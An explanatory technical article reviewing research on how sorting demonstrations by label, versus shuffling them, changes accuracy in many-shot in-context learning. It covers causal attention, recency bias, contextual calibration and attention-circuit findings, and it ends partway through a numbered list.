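# Label-sorted and shuffled demonstration order in many-shot in-context learning

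## What does sorting by label change in a prompt?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from worked examples in its prompt (the input text), without any change to its weights. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its correct answer. The query, a new input without an answer, follows the last demonstration, and the model answers it by continuing the text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the practice in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where they tested GPT-3 this way on several dozen language tasks.

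How a model learns from demonstrations is still disputed. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several proposed explanations, including Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning (learning how to learn). Some of these leave little room for the order of the demonstrations to matter. For example, Bayesian inference that treats the demonstrations as independent draws gives the same result in any order.

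Sorting demonstrations by label badly hurts language models in long prompts. In a classification task, every answer comes from a fixed list of labels, the label space. Shuffled order puts the demonstrations in random order, while label-sorted order puts all demonstrations with the same label next to each other in a label group. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that sorting 1,169 demonstrations lowered accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, while sorting a handful lowered it very little. Sorting also changes the text of a short prompt much less than that of a long one.

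### Prompt length and causal attention

The number of demonstrations in a prompt is its shot count. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit in its context window (the longest text a model can process at once), typically 10 to 100. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A few-shot prompt has at most a few dozen demonstrations, and a many-shot prompt has hundreds or thousands. Many-shot prompts became practical once windows grew. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) cites windows of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. Of the Llama-2 models that Bertsch and colleagues used, the original can fit 145 demonstrations from Clinic-150, a dataset of short requests to a digital assistant, in its 4,096-token window. A version fine-tuned for a 32,000-token window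 can fit 1,169.

These models use causal attention. Attention updates a model's internal representation of each token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens, and "causal" means that the mix excludes later tokens. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, write this as a mask that the model adds to the attention scores of token *i*. The mask is 0 for every position *j* ≤ *i* and minus infinity for every *j* > *i*. A softmax then converts the scores to weights, giving the later positions a weight of exactly zero. In a prompt with ten demonstrations, the model therefore processes the first without information from the other nine, but can use all nine earlier ones when it processes the last. The query comes at the end, so the model can use all ten demonstrations when it processes the query.

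A demonstration's internal representation therefore depends on what comes before it in the prompt, an effect called contextualisation. Xiang and colleagues measured how much position matters by moving one demonstration step by step through a ten-demonstration prompt while keeping the others in the same relative order. In Llama2-chat-7B, a causal model, the similarity between a token's representations at different positions fell as low as about 0.55. It typically stayed above 0.90 in Flan-T5-XL, where input tokens attend to one another in both directions.

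Predictions also changed with the order of the demonstrations, an effect called order sensitivity. The same researchers gave each test case 20 random orders of its ten demonstrations and examined the cases that a majority vote across those orders got right. On SST-5, a sentiment task with five labels, at least one order produced a wrong answer in 58.4% of those cases for Llama2-chat-13B, against 6.7% for Flan-T5-XXL. This comparison only suggests that the mask plays a role, because the two models also differ in architecture and training, and the gap was far narrower on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions (19.5% against 11.1%).

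In a theoretical analysis, *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) studied transformers with a particular setting of their parameters on linear regression problems. The model converges to the optimal solution when attention runs in both directions. With causal attention, it follows online gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to reach the optimum even with unlimited examples. Online gradient descent updates on one example at a time, so its result can depend on the order of the examples.

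### A prompt with six demonstrations

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected the requests in Clinic-150 from crowd workers and labelled each with the user's intent. Three of those requests, three invented ones and an invented query make a prompt short enough to show in full.

| Place | Shuffled order | Label-sorted order |
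|---|---|---|
| 1 | can you tell me a joke about politicians → **tell joke** | move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking → **transfer** |
| 2 | move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking → **transfer** | send 50 dollars to my brother → **transfer** |
| 3 | is rice ok after 3 days in the refrigerator → **food expiration** | is rice ok after 3 days in the refrigerator → **food expiration** |
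| 4 | say something funny → **tell joke** | how long do eggs keep → **food expiration** |
| 5 | send 50 dollars to my brother → **transfer** | can you tell me a joke about politicians → **tell joke** |
| 6 | how long do eggs keep → **food expiration** | say something funny → **tell joke** |
| Query | put 20 dollars into my savings → ? | put 20 dollars into my savings → ? |

Both columns contain the same six demonstrations. Sorting has removed nothing and relabelled nothing, and each label still has two demonstrations.

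What has changed is, to begin with, the neighbours. In the shuffled column no demonstration stands next to another with its own label. In the sorted column three of the five adjacent pairs match. (A random order of these six would have one matching pair on average.)

Sorting also moves demonstrations of some labels closer to the query and others farther away. The right answer here is *transfer*, and the nearest transfer demonstration is two places before the query in the shuffled prompt but five places before it in the sorted one. If the query had asked for a joke, sorting would have brought the nearest matching demonstration closer, from three places before the query to one.

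Finally, sorting makes the sequence of labels easier to guess. Guessing that each label repeats the previous one is never right in the shuffled column, but it is right three times out of five in the sorted one. This rule doesn't work at the query, because the last label before it, *tell joke*, doesn't indicate whether the user wants a joke.

### The same changes with 151 labels

The following figures extend this to Clinic-150. They are calculated, not measured, and assume that every demonstration and query has a label drawn at random from 151 equally likely ones, and that the label groups in a sorted prompt are in random order. The number of labels and the average demonstration length, 22.3 tokens including formatting, come from Bertsch and colleagues.

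Treating all labels as equally frequent is a close approximation. The dataset of Larson and colleagues has 150 intents with 100 training requests each, plus an "out of scope" label for requests that match none of them. In the version that Bertsch and colleagues used, that label has 250 training requests. Using its true frequency raises the chance that two random demonstrations share a label from 0.66% to 0.67%.

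With *L* labels and *n* demonstrations, the expected number of different labels in the prompt is

*D* = *L* × [1 − (1 − 1/*L*)^*n*].

A sorted prompt has *D* label groups and *D* − 1 boundaries between them. Two adjacent demonstrations have the same label unless a boundary separates them, so the share of matching pairs is about (*n* − *D*)/(*n* − 1). For 100 demonstrations, *D* is about 73, and roughly 27 of the 99 adjacent pairs match. In a shuffled prompt, the share is 1/*L* at any length.

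| Number of demonstrations | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations per label | 0.07 | 0.66 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Adjacent pairs with the same label, shuffled | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adjacent pairs with the same label, sorted | 3% | 27% | 71% | 87% |
| Chance that the query's label occurs in the prompt | 6% | 49% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Places back to the nearest demonstration with the query's label, if there is one, shuffled | 5 | 45 | 132 | 150 |
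| The same distance, sorted | 5 | 50 | 249 | 580 |

At ten demonstrations there is almost nothing to sort. With 151 possible labels, all ten demonstrations have different labels in about 74% of prompts, so sorting them only produces another random order. Bertsch and colleagues also note that with few examples per class, a sorted prompt resembles a randomly ordered one. In 94% of prompts, no demonstration has the query's label, so reordering cannot move a matching one closer to the query. The model can still answer correctly because the researchers used constrained decoding, which restricts the output to valid labels. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) attributes the steady gains on classification tasks with many classes to additional demonstrations covering more of the label space.

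At 1,169 demonstrations, the two orders are very different. The average label group in the sorted prompt is nearly eight demonstrations long, so a typical demonstration has neighbours of its own label on both sides. New labels also appear more slowly. The first 100 demonstrations cover about 14 labels in the sorted prompt, compared with about 73 in the shuffled one. Halfway through, the counts are 76 and 148. Under causal attention, a demonstration can be contextualised only by the text before it, so sorting limits the range of labels that can contribute.

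Sorting puts the nearest demonstration with the query's label farther from the query, on average. In a shuffled prompt, each demonstration has a 1 in 151 chance of sharing the query's label, so the nearest match is on average about 150 demonstrations, or 3,400 tokens, before the query. Lengthening the prompt further hardly changes this distance. In a sorted prompt, the group with the query's label can be anywhere, and on average half of all the other demonstrations lie between it and the query. The nearest match is then about 580 demonstrations, or 13,000 tokens, before the query, and this distance keeps growing as the prompt gets longer.

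Sorting does not change the average distance between the query and the demonstrations that share its label, which is 585 places in both orders. It does change the distance to the nearest one, because it groups each label's demonstrations together, while shuffling scatters them throughout the prompt. If the query's label is grouped last, a match comes directly before the query, but if it is grouped first, the nearest match is about 1,160 places away, or some 26,000 tokens. In the sorted prompt, the nearest match is closer than the shuffled average for around 20 of the 151 labels and further away for the other 130. This order would hurt the accuracy of a model with a recency bias, which is a tendency to predict labels that appeared near the end of the prompt.

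Sorting makes the next label easier to predict. Guessing that it repeats the previous label is right 0.7% of the time in the shuffled prompt and 87% of the time in the sorted one. The average uncertainty about the next label drops from 7.2 bits, equivalent to a uniform choice among 151 labels, to a little over 1 bit. As in the toy prompt, this pattern holds for the demonstrations but not for the query, where repeating the last label is right only once in 151 times.

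### Why demonstrations per label matters more than length

Sorting therefore changes a short Clinic-150 prompt slightly and a long one drastically, because its effect depends on the number of demonstrations per label. When every label has exactly *m* demonstrations, the share of neighbouring pairs with the same label after sorting is very nearly 1 − 1/*m*, almost regardless of the number of labels. That share is zero with one demonstration per label, about half with two, two thirds with three and seven eighths with eight.

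Once a randomly drawn prompt is long enough to contain nearly every label, the nearest demonstration with the query's label is about *L* places back in shuffled order and *n*/2 in sorted order, where *L* is the number of labels and *n* is the number of demonstrations. The sorted distance is the shuffled distance multiplied by half the number of demonstrations per label, a factor of 3.9 for 1,169 demonstrations.

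Prompt length in tokens is a poor substitute for the number of demonstrations per label. *LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures prompt size in rounds, where one round contains one demonstration of every label. In its Discovery dataset, where the task is to choose the connecting word or phrase between two sentences, there are 174 labels and a single round takes up about 10,000 tokens. Sorting that prompt by label cannot place two demonstrations with the same label next to each other, because each label appears only once. In TacRED, where the task is to name the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, there are 41 labels, and three rounds (123 demonstrations) also take up about 10,000 tokens. When Li and colleagues grouped those 123 demonstrations by label, the share of neighbouring pairs with the same label rose from under 2% to 67%. Clinic-150 would need 453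 demonstrations to reach three per label.

Sorting can also group many matching labels together in a short prompt if there are few labels to choose from. The coarse version of TREC, a dataset of questions classified by the type of answer they call for, has six labels. If ten demonstrations were drawn at random with each label equally likely, about 55% of adjacent pairs would share a label after sorting. Reaching that level on Clinic-150 takes about 280 demonstrations. The actual figure for TREC will differ somewhat because one of its labels is much rarer than the rest. Still, evidence that sorting is harmless in prompts with ten demonstrations and 151 possible labels does not show that it is harmless when there are only six.

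This makes it harder to interpret any experiment that adds demonstrations from a fixed label space and finds that the penalty for sorting grows. A model that lost a little accuracy for every matching pair of neighbours, by the same mechanism at every length, would show almost no loss on Clinic-150 at 10 demonstrations and a large one at 1,169. A model that processed long prompts differently from short ones would also show this pattern, so a growing loss is not enough by itself to show that in-context learning works differently in long prompts.

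Separating the effect of demonstrations per label from that of prompt length requires prompts of different lengths with the same number of demonstrations per label. The easy way to get them is to vary the number of labels. Bertsch and colleagues made suitable datasets when they randomly excluded half the labels of Clinic-150 and of Banking-77, a set of customer requests to a bank, to test whether the number of labels determines where accuracy levels off. With 75 of the Clinic-150 labels, about 580 demonstrations would give the same 7.7 per label as the full 1,169, and the same 87% of matching neighbours, in half the text. If the sorting penalty were as large as in the full prompt, that would suggest demonstrations per label are the cause. A much smaller penalty would suggest the cause is length, or absolute distance from the query, which also halves. The test would still be imperfect, because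 choosing among 75 labels is easier than choosing among 151.

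## How much accuracy does sorting cost in long and short prompts?

Two studies tested the same long prompts in shuffled and label-sorted order on seven models that could do the task. All seven scored lower when the prompts were sorted, and four lost between 26% and 30% of their score. There is less evidence on short prompts, because most experiments compare random orders with one another and don't single out the sorted ones.

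### 1,169 demonstrations on Clinic-150

Bertsch and colleagues used five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. Most of their analysis covers five models of about 7 billion parameters. Three are versions of Llama-2 with context windows of 4,096, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, and the others are Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested each model on 250 held-out inputs per dataset. They shuffled the training data ten times, built prompts from the first *n* demonstrations of each shuffle, and averaged the ten scores. Because they used constrained decoding, low scores reflect wrong labels rather than garbled names for the right ones.

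They report the effect of sorting for one model, Llama-2 with a 32,000-token context window, on one dataset, Clinic-150. The accuracy loss grew steadily as they added demonstrations, reaching 25.7 points at 1,169 demonstrations.

With those 1,169 demonstrations in shuffled order, the model classified 84.4% of the test requests correctly. Sorting therefore reduced its accuracy to about 58.7%. The original Llama-2 reached a similar 60.9% with 145 shuffled demonstrations, roughly an eighth as many. The two versions perform similarly on short prompts, though the 32,000-token one is worse in some settings.

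Sorting randomly selected demonstrations lowered accuracy by nearly five times as much as choosing better demonstrations raised it. Bertsch and colleagues picked demonstrations separately for each query with BM25, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. With a full window, this raised the same model's accuracy on Clinic-150 from 84.4% to 89.8%.

Chance variation among the 250 test requests cannot explain a gap this large. If we treat the two scores as independent, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which puts the loss in accuracy between 18 and 33 points.

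A bigger uncertainty is the order of the label groups, which Bertsch and colleagues do not state. If the groups were always in the same order (alphabetical, for example), the same labels came last in every sorted prompt, and the loss in accuracy could depend on which labels those were. They also do not state how many sorted prompts they ran. They probably ran several, because a single run on 250 requests can only produce scores that are multiples of 0.4%, and 58.7% is not.

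### Why random reordering matters less in long prompts

Long prompts were more sensitive to sorting than short ones but less sensitive to random reordering. Bertsch and colleagues reshuffled the demonstrations in a prompt three times and counted how many predictions changed. On every dataset, the share that changed was less than half as large with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10.

Part of the explanation is that the two results use different measures. A prediction can change without affecting accuracy, since the model can switch from one wrong label to another. Accuracy also limits how many predictions can change. If a model is right 84.4% of the time in each of two orders, its predictions can differ on at most 31% of requests, because at least one of two different answers must be wrong.

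Models are much less accurate with ten demonstrations, so there is no such limit there. The 80,000-token Llama-2 gained an average of 36.8 points across the five datasets between 10 and 1,000 demonstrations, which means it was right at most half the time at 10. Some of the fall in changed predictions therefore comes from higher accuracy. But sorting lowered accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points, so it must have changed at least 25.7% of the predictions on that dataset.

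The rest of the explanation is that, as the number of demonstrations per label grows, random orders become more alike in where they place each label, and the sorted order becomes less like any of them. If a label has eight demonstrations in a long prompt, the chance that a shuffle puts all eight in the first half is about 1 in 256. In a sorted prompt with the groups in random order, that chance is close to 1 in 2. For a label with a single demonstration, the chance is 1 in 2 in both orders.

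Counting adjacent demonstrations that share a label leads to the same conclusion. Sorting raises the number of such pairs in the 1,169-demonstration prompt from about 8 to about 1,018, while fewer than one shuffle in 5,000 has 20 or more. Neither three random reorderings nor three million will include anything close to the sorted order.

The two findings are consistent, because a low rate of changed predictions shows only that a model handles the orders that shuffling typically produces. Shuffling practically never sorts the demonstrations by label, but a prompt built from a data file that lists one class after another would have them in that order.

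### Three demonstrations per label on TacRED

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their TacRED prompt with 123 demonstrations (three per label), which is well under half the length of the longest Clinic-150 prompt. They scored the answers to 500 test sentences by F1, which combines the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of true relations that the model finds. They call the shuffled order "scattered" and the sorted order "grouped".

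The table below gives the six models that scored above 10 in shuffled order. Its first column of scores comes from their main evaluation.

| Model | 41 demonstrations, one per label | 123, shuffled | 123, sorted | Change from sorting | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 74.4 | 79.5 | 59.2 | −20.3 | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.6 | 79.6 | 57.3 | −22.3 | 28% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 53.3 | 51.6 | 5.1 | −46.5 | 90% |
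| Qwen-1.5-7B | 38.7 | 45.2 | 33.0 | −12.2 | 27% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 29.7 | 38.9 | 35.6 | −3.3 | 8% |
| InternLM2-7B | 29.6 | 15.5 | 4.8 | −10.7 | 69% |

(Li and colleagues print a change of −9.7 for InternLM2, but their two scores differ by 10.7.)

Sorting caused large losses with only three demonstrations per label, though the size of the loss varied greatly between models. Mistral's score fell from about half the maximum to almost zero, while ChatGLM3 lost 3.3 points, about as much as chance alone could produce with 500 test sentences. The other five losses are much too large to be due to chance. GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest scores in shuffled order, but each still lost over 20 points.

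Five of the six models also did worse with 123 sorted demonstrations than with only 41 demonstrations. GPT-4-turbo scored 74.4 with one demonstration per label and 59.2 with three per label, grouped together. Something about the sorted prompt actively hurt accuracy, at least on this task. If neighbouring demonstrations with the same label were merely redundant, the sorted prompt should have scored about as well as the short one.

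The remaining seven models scored 8 or less in shuffled order, and three of them scored zero in both orders. Their results can't show how much sorting reduces accuracy, because they had little or no accuracy to lose. Two of them scored 2.6 points higher after grouping but stayed below 4. One of these two was a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 with a 32,000-token window, the same kind of model that lost 25.7 points on Clinic-150. No model therefore has a usable sorting result in both studies.

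The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain for other reasons. Li and colleagues gave every model the same demonstrations and report one score for each order, so an unusual set of examples would have affected all the models. Scores on this benchmark can also change a lot without any sorting. Claude 3 Opus, which was not part of the grouping test, fell from 74.1 with two demonstrations per label to 35.4 with three. As with Clinic-150, the order of the label groups is not stated.

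TacRED is an awkward task for studying long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues left it out of their analysis because they saw accuracy fall between 1 and 10 demonstrations, and Mistral gained nothing from a second and third demonstration per label even in shuffled order. Still, accuracy moved in the same direction for all six usable models, and a separate group of researchers found a loss on a different task, Clinic-150, using a different measure. There is good evidence that sorting can do serious harm in long prompts, but the size of the harm to expect from a given model remains uncertain.

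### Short prompts with few labels

Because a short Clinic-150 prompt leaves almost nothing to sort, a fair test of short prompts needs a task with few labels.

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that good demonstration orders could bring a model close to the best published results, while poor ones could reduce its accuracy almost to chance. The tasks included SST-2, which has two sentiment labels, and AG News, which has four news topics. This summary of the findings comes from *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also compares the effect of order with the effect of choosing different demonstrations.

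Li, Wang and colleagues used two demonstrations per label, so their classification prompts had 8 to 28 demonstrations. For each task they drew ten sets of demonstrations, tried ten random orders of each, and scored every combination on 500 test items. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 1.97 points when only the order changed and 2.25 points when only the demonstrations changed. These averages cover 15 models and include some tasks with free-form answers.

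Some models were far more sensitive to order. In a larger test on DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topic labels, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 32.6% accuracy across 128 random orders of 28 demonstrations but reached 64.3% in its best order. An order chosen on separate development data reached 63.7%, so the improvement was not specific to the test items. Llama-3.1-8B's gap of nearly 32 points between its average and best orders was exceptional, since the median gap among the 12 models in that test was 4.5 points.

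The researchers in this study grouped each set of demonstrations by label, in alphabetical order, but only as a starting point for random permutations. They report no accuracy for the grouped order itself, and random permutations rarely reproduce it. With two demonstrations per label, 1 random order in 105 is label-sorted for AG News, which has four labels, and about 1 in 200 trillion for DBPedia. The experiment shows that order matters in short prompts, but it doesn't show that sorted order is one of the harmful ones.

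A direct comparison comes from *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026), a content moderation study that used language models to detect promotion of illegal goods and services in tweets and search results. Its main task has two labels, *illicit* and *benign*. The order experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an instruction-tuned model related to the Mistral model that did so badly on sorted TacRED prompts.

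Wu and colleagues placed all demonstrations of one class together, at the beginning or the end of the prompt, and compared this with the usual mixed order. Accuracy dropped noticeably when the prompt had 32 or more demonstrations. They plot the drop but don't give its size in the text. False positives also depended on which label came last, which is consistent with a recency bias.

They also shuffled fixed sets of demonstrations and measured how much F1 varied. The table shows those results for the two-label task alongside the neighbour counts that apply if half the demonstrations have each label.

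| Number of demonstrations | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of F1 across random orders, in points | 3.1 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Share of random orders that are label-sorted | 1 in 3 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 6,435 | about 1 in 10^18 |
| Adjacent pairs with the same label, shuffled | 33% | 43% | 47% | 49% |
| Adjacent pairs with the same label, sorted | 67% | 86% | 93% | 98% |

As on Clinic-150, random reordering mattered less in the longer prompts, while grouping by label began to lower accuracy. These trends are compatible because, with two labels, a random order of four demonstrations is often sorted, so an experiment with random orders includes the effect of sorting. With 16 demonstrations, almost no random orders are sorted.

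However, order sensitivity barely declined when Wu and colleagues tested a version of the task with 13 labels. The standard deviation stayed near 1.8 points from 4 to 16 demonstrations and was still 1.6 points at 64. The 64-demonstration prompt has only about five demonstrations per label, so its random orders may still differ in ways that affect the model.

The four-demonstration result puts a rough limit on the cost of sorting in a very short prompt. Suppose a share *p* of random orders is sorted, and that sorted orders score *d* points lower on average than the others. That difference alone would give the scores a standard deviation of

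*d* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)].

Other effects of order can only add to the variation that sorting causes. If a third of orders are sorted (*p* = 1/3) and the measured standard deviation is 3.1 points, the accuracy lost to sorting, *d*, can be at most about 6.5 points. If three demonstrations have one label and one has the other, half of all orders are sorted and the limit is about 6 points. The calculation assumes that the researchers tried enough orders to estimate the standard deviation well. It is not very informative for eight demonstrations, because sorted orders are so rare that even a loss of 25 points would fit within the measured variation.

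### Comparing prompts with similar numbers of demonstrations per label

On Clinic-150 and the two-label moderation task, sorting reduced accuracy more in longer prompts. In both experiments, the longer prompts also had more demonstrations per label. Comparing different tasks is the best available way to separate the effect of prompt length from that of demonstrations per label.

| | Moderation, two labels | TacRED | Clinic-150 |
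|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 2 | 41 | 151 |
| Number of demonstrations | 4 | 123 | 1,169 |
| Demonstrations per label | 2 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Adjacent pairs with the same label, shuffled | 33% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Adjacent pairs with the same label, sorted | 67% | 67% | 87% |
| Loss from sorting, in points | at most about 6.5 (F1, calculated) | 3.3 to 46.5 (F1) | 25.7 (accuracy) |

The short moderation prompt and the long TacRED prompt have similar numbers of demonstrations per label and the same share of matching neighbours after sorting. Yet sorting lowered scores by at most about 6.5 points with the short prompt, and by over 20 points with the long one in GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Mistral-7B-v0.2, which appears in both studies in different versions, dropped by at most 6.5 points with the short prompt and 46.5 with the long one. This suggests that the number of demonstrations per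 label does not fully explain the loss.

This is weak evidence that length is responsible, however. Sorting changed the moderation prompt less, because with only two labels, a third of neighbouring pairs already match in shuffled order. The instructions in that prompt also named and defined both labels, so the model could use those definitions if the demonstrations were unhelpful. The TacRED prompt did not list the relations, so the model could find the 41 label names only in the demonstrations. If it failed to use some of the label groups, it would lose those names as well as the examples.

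Comparing TacRED with Clinic-150 gives no sign that prompt length by itself adds much to the loss from sorting. The Clinic-150 prompt had more than twice as many tokens and more than twice as many demonstrations per label. The model tested on it lost 30% of its score, while GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-1.5 lost 26% to 28% on TacRED. The models and tasks differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the gap would probably be larger if the loss rose steeply with length.

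Sorting therefore does hurt more as demonstrations are added to a fixed task, but it remains unproven that prompt length itself is the reason. One test still missing is sorting on a task with few labels and exactly three demonstrations of each. The six-label TREC dataset, which Bertsch and colleagues already used, would need only 18 demonstrations. If sorting those lowered the score by a quarter, as it did for several models on TacRED, a long prompt would not be necessary for a large loss.

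These figures are limited evidence about current systems because they come from older models. The losses on Clinic-150 and TacRED come from models from 2023 and 2024, and the 2026 moderation study also used an older Mistral model. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B up to 3,000 Clinic-150 demonstrations, but they report no results with sorted prompts for either model.

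Some newer models are still sensitive to demonstration order, at least in short prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues randomly reordered 28 DBPedia demonstrations and found that accuracy varied with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points for Gemma-3-27B but 6.1 points for GPT-5-nano, which was released the same year. GPT-5-nano's standard deviation was the second highest of the 15 models on that dataset.

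## Does the model favour the labels it saw last?

Some models do, and on a sorted prompt this preference can make them lose nearly all their accuracy. But it doesn't explain every loss. When Li and colleagues broke down their TacRED results by label, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and InternLM2-7B were accurate only on labels from the end of the sorted prompt, while GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost accuracy regardless of the label's position.

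### Recency bias with four demonstrations

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues identified recency bias in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), using film reviews from SST-2. They varied the order of the four demonstrations in each prompt and how many had each label. Half the test reviews were positive, so an accurate model would answer "positive" about half the time.

When a label-sorted prompt showed two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, GPT-3 answered "negative" far more often than "positive". With three positive reviews followed by one negative one, nearly 90% of its answers were negative. GPT-3 also tended to predict the label with the most demonstrations (majority label bias), but in the second prompt the one negative review at the end outweighed the three positive ones before it.

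Changing the order of the demonstrations could lower accuracy to nearly the level of guessing. With one pair of reviews, accuracy was 88.5% when the positive review came last and 51.3% when the negative one did. Reordering four demonstrations could move accuracy between 54.3% and 93.4%.

The bias also extends to earlier answers, though less strongly. Zhao and colleagues also used LAMA, a set of factual statements for the model to complete, such as "Obama was born in". They gave GPT-3 four demonstrations, measured how often it repeated each one's answer, and subtracted how often that answer was correct. The excess was 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points for the first and second demonstrations, and 14.3 and 16.1 points for the third and fourth.

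### Correcting the bias by calibration

These biases mostly shift a model's scores in the same direction for every input. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a probability above 50% of being positive. Raising the threshold to 68% gave 94% accuracy, so the model could distinguish positive from negative reviews, but the usual threshold was too low.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration, which needs no extra labelled data. They replace the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and record the probability that the model gives each label. For a real query, they then compute

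corrected score of a label = probability given the query / probability given the content-free input

and choose the label with the highest score. After one prompt with two demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. A review that the model rates 55% positive would then count as negative, because 0.55/0.618 is 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 is 1.18. In their experiments, the researchers averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs.

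Calibration raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9% with four demonstrations, and from 54.0% to 82.0% with eight. The 175-billion-parameter model gained less than a point on SST-2 with four demonstrations, since it already scored 93.6%, but its accuracy on TREC with eight rose from 45.6% to 66.9%. These gains do not come from correcting recency bias alone. The random demonstrations had unequal numbers of each label, and calibration also corrects for majority label bias and for a preference for words that were common in the training text.

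The same method would be a useful test on a long sorted prompt. Dividing by the content-free scores should recover most of the lost accuracy if sorting merely raises the scores of late labels, but rescaling can't restore accuracy lost because the model no longer gets useful information from the early groups. The calibration experiments stopped at eight demonstrations because longer prompts were too expensive to run.

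### What recency bias would do to a sorted prompt

When demonstrations are sorted by label, the last few label groups get most of any advantage from being near the end of the prompt. If recency bias causes the loss in accuracy, the position profile, which plots each label's accuracy against the place of its demonstrations in the prompt, should be low for the first groups and high for the last. The model should be at least as accurate on queries with late labels as it was in shuffled order, since the bias favours those labels, and its wrong answers should mostly be late labels. Reversing the order of the groups should reverse the profile.

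The two-label moderation task of Wu and colleagues provides some evidence that the model favours the last label, since false positives depended on which label came last. But testing whether the bias rises gradually through the prompt requires a task with many label groups, not just two.

### Position profiles on TacRED

Li and colleagues plotted position profiles for their prompt with 41 labels and three demonstrations of each. In sorted order, Mistral and InternLM2 did well only on labels at the end, as they would with a strong recency bias. Their F1 scores were 5.1 and 4.8. If a model gives one answer per sentence, F1 is close to accuracy, so a model that got two labels right and the other 39 wrong would score 4.9.

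For Mistral at least, the scores rule out the simpler explanation that these models could use only the last part of a long prompt, whether sorted or shuffled. Suppose Mistral used only the last part and correctly answered every query whose label appeared there. To reach its shuffled score of 51.6, that part would have to contain about 26 demonstrations, enough to include at least one demonstration of half the labels. After sorting, the last 26 demonstrations would cover nearly nine complete label groups and give a score of about 21. If Mistral got some of those queries wrong, the part would have to be longer, and the expected sorted score would be higher.

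Mistral actually scored 5.1, so it must have used information from farther back in the shuffled prompt than in the sorted one. The groups near the end of the sorted prompt seem to have kept the model from using labels that it could otherwise use.

InternLM2's scores of 15.5 and 4.8 are closer to what a model would get if it could use only a short stretch of the prompt. But in shuffled order, InternLM2 reached about 60% accuracy on certain labels regardless of where their demonstrations appeared, which does not fit that explanation either.

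Li and colleagues describe the losses of the two strongest models, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as unrelated to the position of the label. In their abstract, they mention a bias towards later labels but not its absence in these two models. ChatGLM3, which lost little from sorting, was also fairly insensitive to position.

The flat profiles are reasonably good evidence against recency bias, even with only about 12 test sentences per label. Suppose recency bias caused all of GPT-4-turbo's 20-point loss, and the loss fell steadily from 40 points in the first group to none in the last. Accuracy would then be about 20 points higher for labels in the second half of the prompt than for those in the first. With 250 test sentences in each half, the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points. A slope that steep should be visible, but noise could obscure a gentler one.

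A single sorted prompt also can't separate the effect of a label's position from its difficulty, because each label appears in only one place and some relations are harder to recognise than others. Comparing each label's accuracy in sorted order with its accuracy in shuffled order would help, but averaging over many orders of the label groups would be better.

A whole set of demonstrations can help more when it is further from the query. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved an unchanged block of five demonstrations between four places in a chat prompt. Two were in the system prompt (the instructions before the user's message), one was just before the query, and one was just after it. Averaged over ten models, placing the block at the very start of the system prompt gave the largest improvement on all four datasets in their main comparison.

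Cobbina and Zhou moved the whole block of demonstrations but never changed the order inside it, so their result doesn't contradict recency bias. Sorting changes which labels come last in the block. A model could do best with its demonstrations at the start of the prompt and still favour the last label among them.

### How attention can favour late labels

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces a possible source of recency bias inside three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The study mainly used prompts with up to twelve short sentences, each belonging to one of two classes. Many of the labels were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn from the prompt which label went with which class.

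The process they describe works like a lookup table and depends on attention heads, the separate units that compute attention within each layer of a model.

1. Heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. The label's position then works as a slot with two parts: a key, which represents the class of the sentence, and a value, which represents the label.
2. At the query, about 90 heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the keys. These reader heads pay more attention to slots with a matching key and copy their values.
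3. Other heads turn the copied values into scores for the possible answers, and a group of brake heads lowers the score of the most recently seen label.

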